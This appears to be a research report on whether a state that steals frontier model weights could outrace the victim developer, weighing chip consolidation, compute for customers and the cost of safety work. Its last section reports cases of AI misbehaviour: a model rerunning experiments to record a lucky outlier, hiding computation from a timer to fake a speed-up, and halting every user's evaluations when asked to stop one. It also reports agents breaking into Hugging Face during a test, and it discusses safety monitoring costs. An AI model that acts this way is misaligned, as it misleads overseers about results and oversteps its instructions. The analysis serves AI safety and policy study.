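The platform matters most for consolidation. Officials who could see what each centre was running and assign work to it would have done much of the preparation for a merger. They could give one project priority by changing the schedule instead of negotiating with dozens of owners. Xi also said in February that China should make full use of its ability to concentrate resources on major undertakings.

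But a network that lends capacity to many users has a different purpose from a single AI project, and most of the evidence suggests that China's effort is spreading out. Wang, in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, writes that the state has put hundreds of billions of yuan into AI ventures, giving priority to early-stage companies. Three large companies from other parts of the technology industry have begun developing their own models, according to The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded*. DeepSeek and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, are each preparing to build or run their own data centres, according to 최's Korean report *딥시크 토목기술자 채용, 中 AI빅테크 IDC위해 부동산으로 사업 확장*.

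DeepSeek is the nearest thing China has to a national champion. Huawei plans to give it most of the 2027 supply of its next training chip, the Ascend 960DT, according to Freedom Bunker's *DeepSeek Is Now Designing Huawei's AI Chips* (2026), an anonymous post that relays a report by The Information. DeepSeek also aims to deploy more than 160,000 Huawei chips. At half an H100 each, they would be about 80,000 H100e, or little more than 2% of China's projected stock. So far, this is a small commercial arrangement. It would matter more if the government began to direct most new chips to one company.

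China might not merge its chips if Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk is right that Xi learned from his crackdown on technology companies not to rely on the state for the breakthroughs needed at the frontier. AI Futures Project looked for a merger in August, and nothing made public since then shows a single national project. A secret project could exist, but it probably doesn't yet have a large share of the country's chips.

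### The victim's country can merge chips too

In AI 2027, American officials plan to use the Defense Production Act to give OpenBrain the data centres of its American competitors, which would raise its share of world compute from 20% to 50%. DeepCent has 10%, so it would go from having half as much compute as OpenBrain to a fifth as much.

If both countries merge their chips, the result again depends on the national totals. If each merged the same fraction, the Chinese project would have 14% of the American project's compute, for a speed ratio of 0.14 at λ = 1 and 0.37 at λ = 0.5. The United States could regain a lead by merging far fewer chips. If the Chinese project had as much compute as an American developer with 10% of the world's total, moving another 10% of world compute to that developer would restore a two-to-one lead. That is about a seventh of American chips.

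Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to increase production for the Korean War. Title I lets the president allocate scarce goods, services and facilities, and make companies prioritize certain orders. Title III lets the government fund purchases, loans and other incentives. The government could buy chips under Title III, but it would probably need the allocation power in Title I to take data centres from unwilling companies.

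The government rationed aluminium and copper with that power during the Korean War but has barely used it since, according to Rozenshtein (2026) in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, first published by Lawfare. He calls these broader authorities largely untested. The Act also doesn't mention taking shares in companies, so it is a doubtful basis for owning a developer outright.

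An order can take effect quickly when the company wants it. On 13 March 2026 the Energy Department ordered the oil company Sable to prioritise pipeline services under Title I, and within days oil was flowing through a Californian pipeline that had been shut for more than a decade (Roosevelt Institute, 2026). California sued, and Sable then went to court to confirm that the order freed it from state law. Google or Meta would be much less willing to give a competitor their chips, and could ask a court to suspend such an order while it considered the case.

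The administration has shown more interest in using the Act as a threat. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke it if Anthropic didn't let the Pentagon use its models on the Pentagon's terms. The dispute ended with the government labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk, according to jhallard's *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* In November, *The Washington Post* reported that Pentagon officials had discussed using the Act as leverage over Nvidia, and that one official said it could force the company to shift production to military projects. Attack of the Fanboy relays the story in *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act*, along with a Pentagon official's denial that the discussions took place. Controlling Nvidia's output would be a powerful way to consolidate compute, since most of the world's AI compute is less than a year old.

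Official US policy leans away from merging the nation's chips into one project. When the White House announced its executive order and industry accord in September 2026, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). The Energy Department's Genesis Mission does bring companies and national laboratories together, but for scientific research. Its partners have committed more than $800 million in computing, models and other support, according to Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Who's Going to Pay for the AI Boom?* That is less than 2% of what OpenAI alone planned to spend on compute in 2026.

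If both governments decided to merge their chips on the same day, the United States might well finish first, despite the lawsuits. Five companies own most of its chips, its sites are larger, and its developers already rent from one another. China's government would face less resistance, but it would have more owners, more types of chip and weaker links to deal with. However, the thief's government could start earlier, because it can prepare before the theft, while the victim's government has to notice the theft, agree that it matters and then act.

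How long a merger could take and still help depends on the race. If the American government doubles the victim's research compute partway through the earlier example, at λ = 1 the victim still wins as long as the extra chips are working before month 7. But the thief needed 1.5 times the victim's compute to be that fast, and China would have to merge nearly all its chips to reach that, even on the higher estimates of its share.

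The government might not act even after a theft is detected. Multiplying the answers to Dean's small poll gives only about a 16% chance that the government would learn of such a theft within a month and then raise security to the highest level within six months. Merging competing companies' chips would be more drastic than improving security, so a prompt merger is probably even less likely. A visible Chinese merger might persuade Washington sooner than the theft itself, since officials could compare the size of the two projects without knowing what the thief had stolen.

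## Find out how much of the victim's compute is tied up by customers

The counts so far assume that both sides put the same share of their compute into research. But a commercial developer also needs chips to serve its customers, which leaves fewer for experiments. A state that has stolen a model has no customers, so it could give nearly all its compute to research. On this argument, the victim's research is slower than its total compute suggests, and a thief with far fewer chips could match it.

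### A worked example

Suppose the thief has 10% of the world's compute and uses 90% of it for research, while the victim has 20% and uses half of it for research. The thief then has 9% of the world's compute for research, and the victim has 10%.

| Victim's research share | Victim's research compute | Speed ratio if λ = 1 | Speed ratio if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 units | 0.90 | 0.95 |
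| 66% | 13.2 units | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 16 units | 0.56 | 0.75 |

With equal research shares, a thief with half the victim's compute had a speed ratio of 0.5 at λ = 1. Serving customers takes up some of the victim's compute, which raises the ratio to 0.9, so the thief works almost as fast as the victim despite having half the chips. Most of this gain disappears if the victim raises its research share to 80%.

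In this example, the thief is faster only if the victim gives less than 45% of its compute to research. To win the earlier twelve-month race from three months behind, the thief needs that share to be below about 34% at λ = 1, or 25% at λ = 0.5.

The thief's 90% is also an assumption. A state would want to use the stolen model for its armed forces and industry too, and a company would have its own customers to serve. In the earlier example, a thief with OpenAI's compute caught up with a victim of Anthropic's size after 6.5 months at λ = 1. Catching up would take more than two years if the thief used half its compute for customers and the victim used only a third.

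### How developers divide their compute

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between inference and research, after giving research a higher share in 2024. The 2025 estimate relies on reported spending, with about $8 billion of the $16.3 billion total paying for research compute. Epoch applies this split to OpenAI's chips at the end of the year and gets about 900,000 H100e for research. Even if the split were exactly even, the 90% range for OpenAI's total compute would put the research figure between 600,000 and 1.1 million. The 900,000 estimate could also be somewhat too high, because customers' share seems to have been growing, and a full-year average would then understate their share in December.

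OpenAI's total probably leaves out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Including them could raise the total by up to about 25%, but OpenAI doesn't control those chips and couldn't move them to research.

The newest figures are for Anthropic, which published its finances in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* uses the company's prospectus to work out how it divides its compute.

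| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Paying customers | at most 44% | at most 27% |
| Free users | at most 5% | at most 7% |
| Training, research and internal use | at least 52% | at least 66% |

These are shares of spending, so they match shares of chips only if Anthropic pays about the same per chip for both kinds of work. The research row also includes Anthropic staff's own use of Claude, some of which is unrelated to research. Even so, customers used no more than about a third of Anthropic's compute in 2026.

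Google is harder to judge because Google Cloud serves outside customers but also runs Google's own Gemini models for businesses. Google's chief financial officer said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud in 2025, and expected slightly more than half in 2026. Epoch AI estimated Google DeepMind's research compute from an accounting line of $16.76 billion in 2025 that mostly covers shared AI research. Epoch says this "weakly suggests" that DeepMind used around a million H100e for research, or about 63% of Epoch's median estimate of its total compute. SemiAnalysis estimates that training takes about 40% of all Google's compute, which would be nearly nine-tenths of DeepMind's total on Epoch's figures. Because the two estimates differ so much, it is only a guess that research takes most of DeepMind's compute.

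OpenAI has published no comparable breakdown for 2026 because it filed its own prospectus confidentially. Its research share fell between 2024 and 2025, while Anthropic's rose between 2025 and 2026, so an industry average would be of little use in assessing a particular theft.

### What AI 2027 assumed

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* gives a full breakdown for the leading company. Dean labels this part of the forecast a best guess.

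| Use of compute | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 33% | 30% | 28% | 20% | 13% |
| Experiments | 4% | 5% | 6% | 14% | 35% |
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 20% | 27% | 22% |
| Automated researchers | 1% | 3% | 4% | 6% | 6% |

The remaining 2–4% goes to monitoring. Synthetic data is training material that the company's own models write. Dean expects customers' share to fall because in 2027 the company will delay releasing its best models, which will be more useful for its own research by then. Customers' compute still grows, from about 75,000 H100s in 2024 to 2 million H100e in 2027. Compute for experiments grows fastest because automated researchers are plentiful by then and the compute for testing their ideas is scarce.

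Dean puts customers' share of compute at 30%. That was too low for OpenAI in 2025, for which Epoch's figure is half, but it is close to Anthropic's share in 2026, which was at most 34% with free users included.

The experiments row looks less reliable. Epoch found that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to research and experiments, not to the final training runs. If so, experiments already took more than a quarter of OpenAI's compute, compared with 4% in Dean's table. Part of the difference may come from different definitions of an experiment. But if Epoch is right, much of the shift towards experiments has already happened, so a victim has much less to gain from it than a rise from 4% to 35% implies.

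In Dean's forecast, the company uses 83% of its compute for research, including training, by late 2027. A thief that used 90% of its compute this way would get almost no advantage from having no customers. If it had half the victim's total compute, its speed ratio would be 0.54 at λ = 1, close to the half speed that the scenario gives DeepCent.

### The effect on the estimates for China

As estimated earlier, a Chinese project with two-thirds of the country's chips would have 45–64% of OpenAI's projected compute at the end of 2026 and 66–94% of Anthropic's. The table adjusts those figures for the compute used to serve customers, assuming that the thief gives 90% of its compute to research, OpenAI 50% and Anthropic 66%.

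| Victim | Speed ratio if λ = 1 | Speed ratio if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.81–1.15 | 0.90–1.07 |
| Anthropic | 0.90–1.28 | 0.95–1.13 |

Subtracting the compute the victim uses to serve customers takes the thief from clearly slower than OpenAI to about equal. At the top of these ranges, the thief is faster than either victim, but it needs 20 months to close a three-month starting gap if its speed ratio is 1.15, and about 11 months if the ratio is 1.28. It wins only if the victim would need more than 23 months to get from the stolen version to the decisive capability in the first case, or more than about 14 in the second. The victim would also have to keep serving customers at the same rate throughout.

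### How quickly a victim could switch

Anthropic seems able to move chips easily between uses. It says it runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", but does not disclose how it decides the split. Most of the difficulty in moving chips from customers to research would therefore come from money and customers, though some chips are poorly suited to research.

Some chips, like the H20, are better at running models than training them, and developers are starting to use chips built only for inference. The Cerebras WSE-3, for example, has several thousand times the memory bandwidth of an H100 but so little memory that one chip can hold only a fairly small model. A victim couldn't do much training on such chips, but it could use them to run automated researchers and write synthetic data, which together take 28% of compute in Dean's late-2027 column. He keeps automated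 researchers at 6% because more of them would leave too little compute for their experiments.

**Other companies' clouds.** Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Claude on their own clouds. Epoch estimates that these sales used roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025, and Anthropic may be unable to move that compute to research.

**New chips.** A victim can keep serving its existing customers and put all its new chips into research. If its compute grows fourfold a year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025, a victim that starts with 50% of its compute on research and freezes its customers' compute reaches 75% after six months and 80% after about eight. However, it has to turn away growth in customer demand.

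A rich victim can also rent more compute, though it costs more per unit at short notice. Epoch AI cited reports that Anthropic would double its compute spending from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6 billion in the second, which is consistent with the half-year total in the prospectus. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term compute, which turned an operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

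**Contracts for compute.** Anthropic has long contracts with its compute suppliers, but its customers can leave at any time (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). According to Reuters, about 80% of an earlier total of $518 billion in commitments was non-cancellable or payable whether or not Anthropic used the compute (relayed in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*). The risk for investors is that revenue could fall while the bills stay the same. In a race, though, the contracts should keep Anthropic supplied with chips even if customers leave, as long as it can pay.

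Anthropic could pay its commitments for a while without any revenue. It has $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), and about $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). At that rate, the cash would last nearly two years, not counting staff and other costs. The company also expected $84.6 billion from its share sale and a private placement. However, the annual bill will rise as more capacity arrives, and few other developers could have done the same.

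Anthropic's deal to rent compute from SpaceXAI will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, and from early 2027 either side can end it with 90 days' notice. A victim that relied on such a deal could lose research compute in about three months.

Nearly 12,000 organisations each spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic, and about 250 spend $10 million or more, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Many of them have built Claude into their work, and if Anthropic cut them off, they would probably go to a competitor and might not return. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that if it allocates its compute badly, it may fail to train competitive models or to serve its customers adequately, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

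Outside shareholders would find it hard to stop Anthropic from moving compute from customers to research, since its seven founders would control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. Mowshowitz reads the company's core business plan as recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build better AI, and says the company tells investors it will lose to its rivals without this. Investors who bought shares on that basis have less reason to object if research takes more of the compute.

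### What developers did in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's prospectus gives the clearest evidence of a developer putting research before customers. The company says it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", with more demand than it could serve. Yet in the first half of 2026 it devoted at least two-thirds of its compute spending to training, research and internal use rather than to serving more customers.

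Anthropic raised the research share of its compute spending by directing growth toward research rather than cutting customers off. In one year, its spending on serving customers grew 2.3-fold, while its spending on training, research and internal use grew about fivefold. This raised the research share by at least eight percentage points, and probably about fourteen. A company that believed it was in a race could presumably move faster, but this is the only well-documented pace.

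Releases delayed to free up compute are harder to identify. Anthropic kept its three newest unreleased models to itself, which saved the compute that customers would have used on them. But a developer may hold back a model for safety reasons or because it is expensive to run, so withholding one is weak evidence that the developer wanted to free up compute.

Meta's experience suggests that even a determined company reallocates compute slowly. In 2025 Meta began a costly push into frontier AI, and its chief executive promised the new laboratory "industry-leading levels of compute". But Epoch's median estimate of the laboratory's share of Meta's chips rose only from 45% at the end of 2024 to about 51% a year later. Epoch calls these estimates rough, and their ranges are very wide. Meta had good reason not to move more chips, because its advertising business earns more than $200 billion a year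 and depends on AI recommendations.

### Whether a switch would come in time

The switch matters most when the thief has about as much total compute as the victim. Suppose each has 10% of the world's compute. A Chinese thief would have to combine nearly all of China's chips to reach that share. The thief gives 90% of its compute to research and the victim gives 50%. The race is again to finish work that would take the victim twelve months at its starting speed, but compute now grows fourfold a year on both sides, so both finish well before month 12.

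| What the victim does | Arrivals if λ = 1 | Arrivals if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps half its compute for customers | thief month 4.9, victim 6.2 | both month 7.2 |
| Freezes customers' compute and gives all new chips to research | thief month 4.9, victim 5.2 | victim month 6.5, thief 7.2 |
| Moves to 80% research at once | victim month 4.3, thief 4.9 | victim month 6.0, thief 7.2 |

If the victim does nothing, the thief wins by more than a month at λ = 1. A freeze cuts that lead to about a week, and at λ = 0.5 it lets the victim win. To win at λ = 1, the victim has to take some compute away from existing customers, and the sooner it does so the better.

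The assumption that both sides' compute grows fourfold favors the thief. In the projection for China earlier in this report, the country's compute stock grows less than twofold in 2026. If the thief's compute only doubled in a year, the thief would arrive in month 5.6 at λ = 1, and a freeze alone would put the victim about two weeks ahead.

But if the victim never noticed the theft, it would not know it was in a race and would have no special reason to turn customers away. The first row of the table would then apply, unless the victim had already begun to move compute away from customers for other reasons.

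### Whether customers make the victim stronger

Customers also pay for chips. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic used a quarter of its compute to serve paying customers, at a cost of at most $2.4 billion, and received $16.3 billion from them. After serving costs, partner fees and marketing, it kept nearly $11 billion, or about 66 cents of each dollar. That was almost twice what it spent on compute for training, research and internal use. Its revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026.

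Serving customers is also getting cheaper. Anthropic says that its September model, Opus 5.5, costs about 40% less per task than its predecessor, Opus 5. A victim that makes similar improvements can earn the same revenue with fewer chips and use the rest for research.

Revenue takes time to turn into chips, which limits this benefit. Anthropic says it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so revenue it earns today mostly pays for chips that arrive next year or later. In a race of six or nine months, the victim has only the chips it has already ordered, plus whatever it can rent at a premium. Over such a period, customers mostly tie up compute the victim could use in the race, and a victim with enough cash would do better without some of them.

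A longer race reverses this. Suppose one victim keeps half its compute for customers, and its total compute grows fourfold a year. Another moves to 80% research at once and loses revenue, so its compute grows only threefold a year, the rate at which Epoch estimates the world's stock grew in 2025. The second victim has more research compute for about 20 months. The first catches up in total research done after about 28 months at λ = 1, or about 31 months at λ = 0.5, and then stays ahead. If chips ordered in advance kept the second victim's compute growing fourfold for the first year, it would hold its lead in research compute for about a year longer. The rates are illustrative, but they suggest that keeping customers leads to more total research only after two or three years.

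The victim would probably do best to cut customers only near the end of the race, roughly as Dean's forecast describes. Until then, revenue gives it an advantage over a rival company, but much less of one over China, which is limited mostly by the supply of chips.

Anthropic's revenue may also fail to keep pace with its compute orders. Revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but growth slowed (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost about $103 billion a year once fully delivered, while third-quarter revenue was $68 billion at an annual rate. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* concludes that annual revenue has to grow to hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the spending. If demand levelled off, the company would have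 to cut its orders or find new investors, and its research compute would grow more slowly even if it kept its customers.

The world's supply of compute also limits how much revenue can buy. In Epoch's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share of the world's compute rises from 20% to about 80% within five years. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as chipmakers can increase total output, however much customers pay.

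## Estimate what a thief saves by skipping safety work

Safety work also takes compute, staff and time from the victim's research, and a thief could skip most of it. Developers test new models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping to make weapons. They do alignment work, which means training models to act as intended and studying how to do this better. They monitor their internal agents, usually with other models. They also use staged deployment, releasing a model to a few users first and running tests between stages.

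Any compute the thief saves by skipping safety work speeds up its research as the earlier formulas describe. Safety work also delays research, but only if the developer's own researchers, human or automated, have to wait for it. For example, a company that spends two months testing a model before releasing it to customers may use the model for its own research throughout, in which case the delay doesn't slow that research.

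### How much compute safety work takes

The blogger Scott Alexander made the lowest estimate, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025). He considered that year's main American proposals, which would require large developers to publish safety policies, test for catastrophic abilities and report what they find. He put the yearly budgets of METR and Apollo Research, another nonprofit that runs such tests, at about $5 million and $15 million. Doing the same work inside a company might cost $25 million, about a thousandth of the cost of a $25 billion training run. People at AI companies told him that most of the cost would come from complexity, personnel and delay, and suggested a figure of 1% of training costs. He added another 1% for possible later rules, such as outside audits. If the United States could train a model ten times as big as China's,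 all these rules together would reduce that advantage to about 9.8 times.

On that estimate, skipping safety work would raise a thief's speed ratio from 0.50 to 0.51. But Alexander was estimating the cost of proposed laws, and developers do much more than those laws require. His estimate also converts delay into money, and in a short race the victim can't easily use money to make up lost time.

He then supposes that his estimate is ten times too low and that there are ten such costs. Training would cost twice as much, and a tenfold lead would become fivefold. That would still be a comfortable lead between nations, but the loss would be serious for OpenAI. A merged Chinese project might have about half of OpenAI's compute, so doubling OpenAI's costs would erase its advantage.

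In his breakdown of the leading company's compute, Dean gives alignment 5% of internal compute (synthetic data, experiments and automated researchers) in 2024 and 3% from 2026. Alignment therefore takes only about 1% of the company's total compute in 2026 and just under 2% in late 2027. Monitoring takes 2% of the total at first and 4% by late 2027. He assumes that a monitor uses a tenth as much compute as the model it watches and reads about half of the text, so monitoring uses 5% as much compute as the work it covers.

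The two rows add up to about 3% of the company's compute in 2026 and 6% in late 2027. A thief that moved that 6% to capabilities research would have about 7% more compute for that research than a developer of the same size.

OpenAI's monitoring adds four times as much compute overhead as Dean assumed. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. The next month, OpenAI introduced a monitoring system for its riskiest work that adds about 20% to the compute that work uses, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. By November it was monitoring its frontier models in most settings, including every internal deployment that uses tools, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). If the same overhead applied to all its research and alignment took another 3%, a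 thief that skipped both would have about 24% more useful research compute from the same chips. This is an upper estimate because OpenAI's 20% figure is only for the work its August system covered.

Developers can also spend far less on safety than they promise. OpenAI pledged 20% of its compute to a team working on the alignment of superintelligent AI, but Fortune (2024) reported that it never fulfilled the pledge and that executives turned down the team's requests. Monitoring inside companies was also patchy until recently. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers who have written with senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, as saying that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed". A thief saves nothing by skipping a safeguard that the victim doesn't use either. So the saving was probably close to Alexander's figure in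 2025 and has grown since the summer of 2026.

Safety work also takes people. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of staff from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams to security, alignment and monitoring, and is shifting well over 100 people towards this work. If, for illustration, that were a tenth of its research staff, its algorithms would improve about 7% more slowly, using the weight of 0.67 that Whitfill and colleagues put on labour. The loss matters less as automated researchers do more of the work. Some of these people protect the weights from theft, and a thief would need its own security staff to guard what it had stolen.

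### Delays that only customers feel

Staged deployment takes the most calendar time, but skipping it would help the thief's research very little. Anthropic let its staff use an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026 and gave it to a few outside partners on 7 April, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. Anthropic's researchers therefore had the model during the six weeks that the partners waited.

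Earlier gaps were longer. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* noted that OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept o1, its first reasoning model, secret for ten months. It argued that competition had since shortened these delays. But in 2026 developers began to hold back their strongest models again. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* used a METR chart to compare Anthropic's internal and public models from late February to late September. The average gap was about 5 points on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which is probably several months of progress, although Anthropic's scale differs from Epoch's.

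Outside testing is much shorter. miclchen collected the published figures in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, mostly with an AI model's help, with some manual checks.

| Model | Outside tester | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
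| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |

These developers allowed less time than the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI recommends, which is at least 20 business days for most such tests. Apollo Research declined to formally assess Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long. Even if every developer adopted the 20-day norm, the tests could run while staff used the model, so a thief that skipped them would save almost no research time.

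A rival company has more to gain than a state from releasing early, because it could sell the model sooner. In a short race, though, new customers could cost it more than they bring in.

### Delays that researchers feel

Some newer precautions do slow the developer's own research. Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic let staff use a new model as soon as it judged the model ready. It kept Mythos Preview out of its internal agent tools for 24 hours while a team ran about a dozen quick checks. The checks missed the most worrying behaviour, which Anthropic found only after staff had begun to use the model.

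Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait after training any model that advances capabilities, during which the model can't help build its successors. Safety work is exempt and can begin once Anthropic approves the model for internal use. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a law that would require a wait of 60 to 90 days for much more capable models. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that the company has also put off its next training run by at least six weeks, but an outright pause differs from routine safety work.

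How much a safety-testing wait slows a developer depends on what it blocks. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) distinguishes between waits that block release, internal use and the training of later versions. annawang favours a wait of 10 days, perhaps rising to 90, on internal use only, while the developer continues training the model. Brinton would go further and allow developers to use only publicly released models for their own research. Under that rule, any delay in releasing a model to customers would also delay research, and a thief would save several months by skipping staged deployment.

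A rough formula estimates how much a victim's research slows if it must wait before using new models internally. Suppose better models double the victim's research speed every D months. If it must wait w months before using each new model, its automated researchers are always w months out of date, so its research speed falls to 2^(−w/D) of what it would be without the wait. The table compares a period of slow acceleration (D = 12) with one like the middle of 2027 in AI 2027, when OpenBrain's multiplier doubles about every two months.

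| Wait before internal use | Victim's speed if D = 12 | Victim's speed if D = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 100% | 99% |
| 14 days | 97% | 85% |
| 60 days | 89% | 50% |
| 90 days | 84% | 36% |

The formula treats research speed as depending entirely on the newest model, so it overstates how much waiting to use that model slows research while people still do much of the work. It does show why the same rule slows research only a little now but could slow it much more later. A thief that ignores a 14-day wait gains an advantage of about 3% in the first case and 17% in the second. The thief might also gain up to two weeks at the start if it steals a model that its victim has trained but not yet cleared for use.

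When OpenAI imposed such a restriction in August, most of the freed chips went to other models. Early tests had suggested that its model Astra might have critical hacking abilities, so OpenAI paused internal work on it that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In the following week, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Other models took up about 85% of the difference. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the compute counted, and that the total fell by only about 2%. Counting chips therefore misses most of what OpenAI gave up, because its researchers had to work with weaker models.

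### How close rivals choose their precautions

The estimate so far holds the victim's spending on safety fixed. But a victim that knows a rival is close behind might cut its own precautions, and the thief would then gain less by skipping safety work.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) contains the best-known model of the advantage a team gains by skipping safety work. Each of n teams has a capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A safe success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each other team, where e is the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, so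 at e = 1 losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

Each team picks the safety level that serves it best, given what the others do. The answer depends on what the teams know:

- If nobody knows any team's capability, not even its own, every team chooses s = µ ÷ (e × n).
- If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x ÷ (e × n − e + 1).
- If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leading team chooses s = Δ ÷ e, where Δ is its lead over the second team.

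In every case, s is capped at 1. The next table uses these formulas to give the probability of disaster when µ = 2 and e = 1.

| Number of teams | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams generally make a disaster more likely here, and so does more knowledge of teams' capabilities. But if teams know only their own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking, extra teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks and extra teams make a weak team less likely to win. If enmity between teams is low, it can be safer for them to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own.

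A theft brings a rival close to the leader, and if the victim detects it, both sides know roughly how large the remaining lead is, so the third formula applies. At e = 1, a victim with a lead of 1 or more takes full precautions. If the theft cuts the lead to 0.1, the victim's safety level falls to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 90%. The victim still wins, because it gives up just enough safety to match a thief that takes no precautions. In this model, then, the thief can't overtake by skipping safety work if the victim has detected the theft.

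An undetected theft is more dangerous for the victim, and it is also the case where skipping safety work helps the thief most. The victim would keep taking full precautions because it believed it was far ahead, so a thief that took none would win from any position less than 1 behind. Armstrong and colleagues don't cover this case, since all their teams have the same kind of information, but the result follows from their scoring rule.

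The model is very simple, since teams choose only once, safety trades against capability at a fixed rate, and precautions never help research. Recent models in which firms choose their speed over time reach less pessimistic results. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two tied firms can both pause while their capabilities are not too far above a safe level, but they race beyond that point. Information about rivals may also have the opposite effect from the one in the simple model. Gan cites a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms find it harder to hold back when capabilities are hidden, as a thief's would be after a secret theft.

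In 2026, developers did not behave as Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts. OpenAI and Anthropic both added precautions while they were close rivals, after incidents had made the danger more obvious. They might behave differently if a hostile state were a few weeks behind them.

The thief has its own reasons to take risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe steps. Unsafe steps earned more and gave faster progress, but made a setback more likely if the participant won or tied. Falling behind made participants more likely to choose unsafe steps. A thief with fewer chips would be in a similar position if it started to fall further behind again after the theft, though governments may not behave like players in a game.

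### When safety work speeds research

Some safety work may pay for itself. An agent that cheats on its task or goes outside its instructions wastes compute and can mislead the people who rely on its results. Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview has several examples:

- After finishing an optimisation task, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most of them repeats of identical code in the hope of a lucky measurement, and recorded one outlier as a new best result.
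- In a test of how much it could speed up the training of a model, it moved the computation to a part of the program that the timer didn't cover.
- A researcher asked an early version to stop one evaluation, and it stopped all similar evaluations by every user, despite warnings to be careful.

Anthropic caught the false speed-up because it checks its test transcripts for cheating. A thief that skipped such checks might accept the result and build on it. If the thief ran thousands of automated researchers and had few people to read their work, such errors could set it back far more than running the monitors would.

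Some alignment training also makes a model more useful. Anthropic staff listed instruction following and checking its own work among the model's weaknesses as a researcher, and several employees work full-time on such problems. A thief would want to fix these too, so it wouldn't save all of the alignment budget. The stolen weights already reflect the victim's alignment training, so the thief would have little to skip until it trains a successor.

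The Hugging Face break-in is the most damaging example. OpenAI had turned off its production safeguards for the test, and said afterwards that it believed they would have prevented the incident, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). It then paused some frontier training for two weeks to strengthen its isolation, monitoring and alignment training. Two weeks is about 4% of a year, roughly the share that Dean's late-2027 monitoring would take up. If monitoring prevented one full stop of that length each year, it would save about as much as it took up. But this pause stopped only part of OpenAI's training, and a thief might not stop at all, even though agents that escaped its control could damage its systems or reveal the theft.

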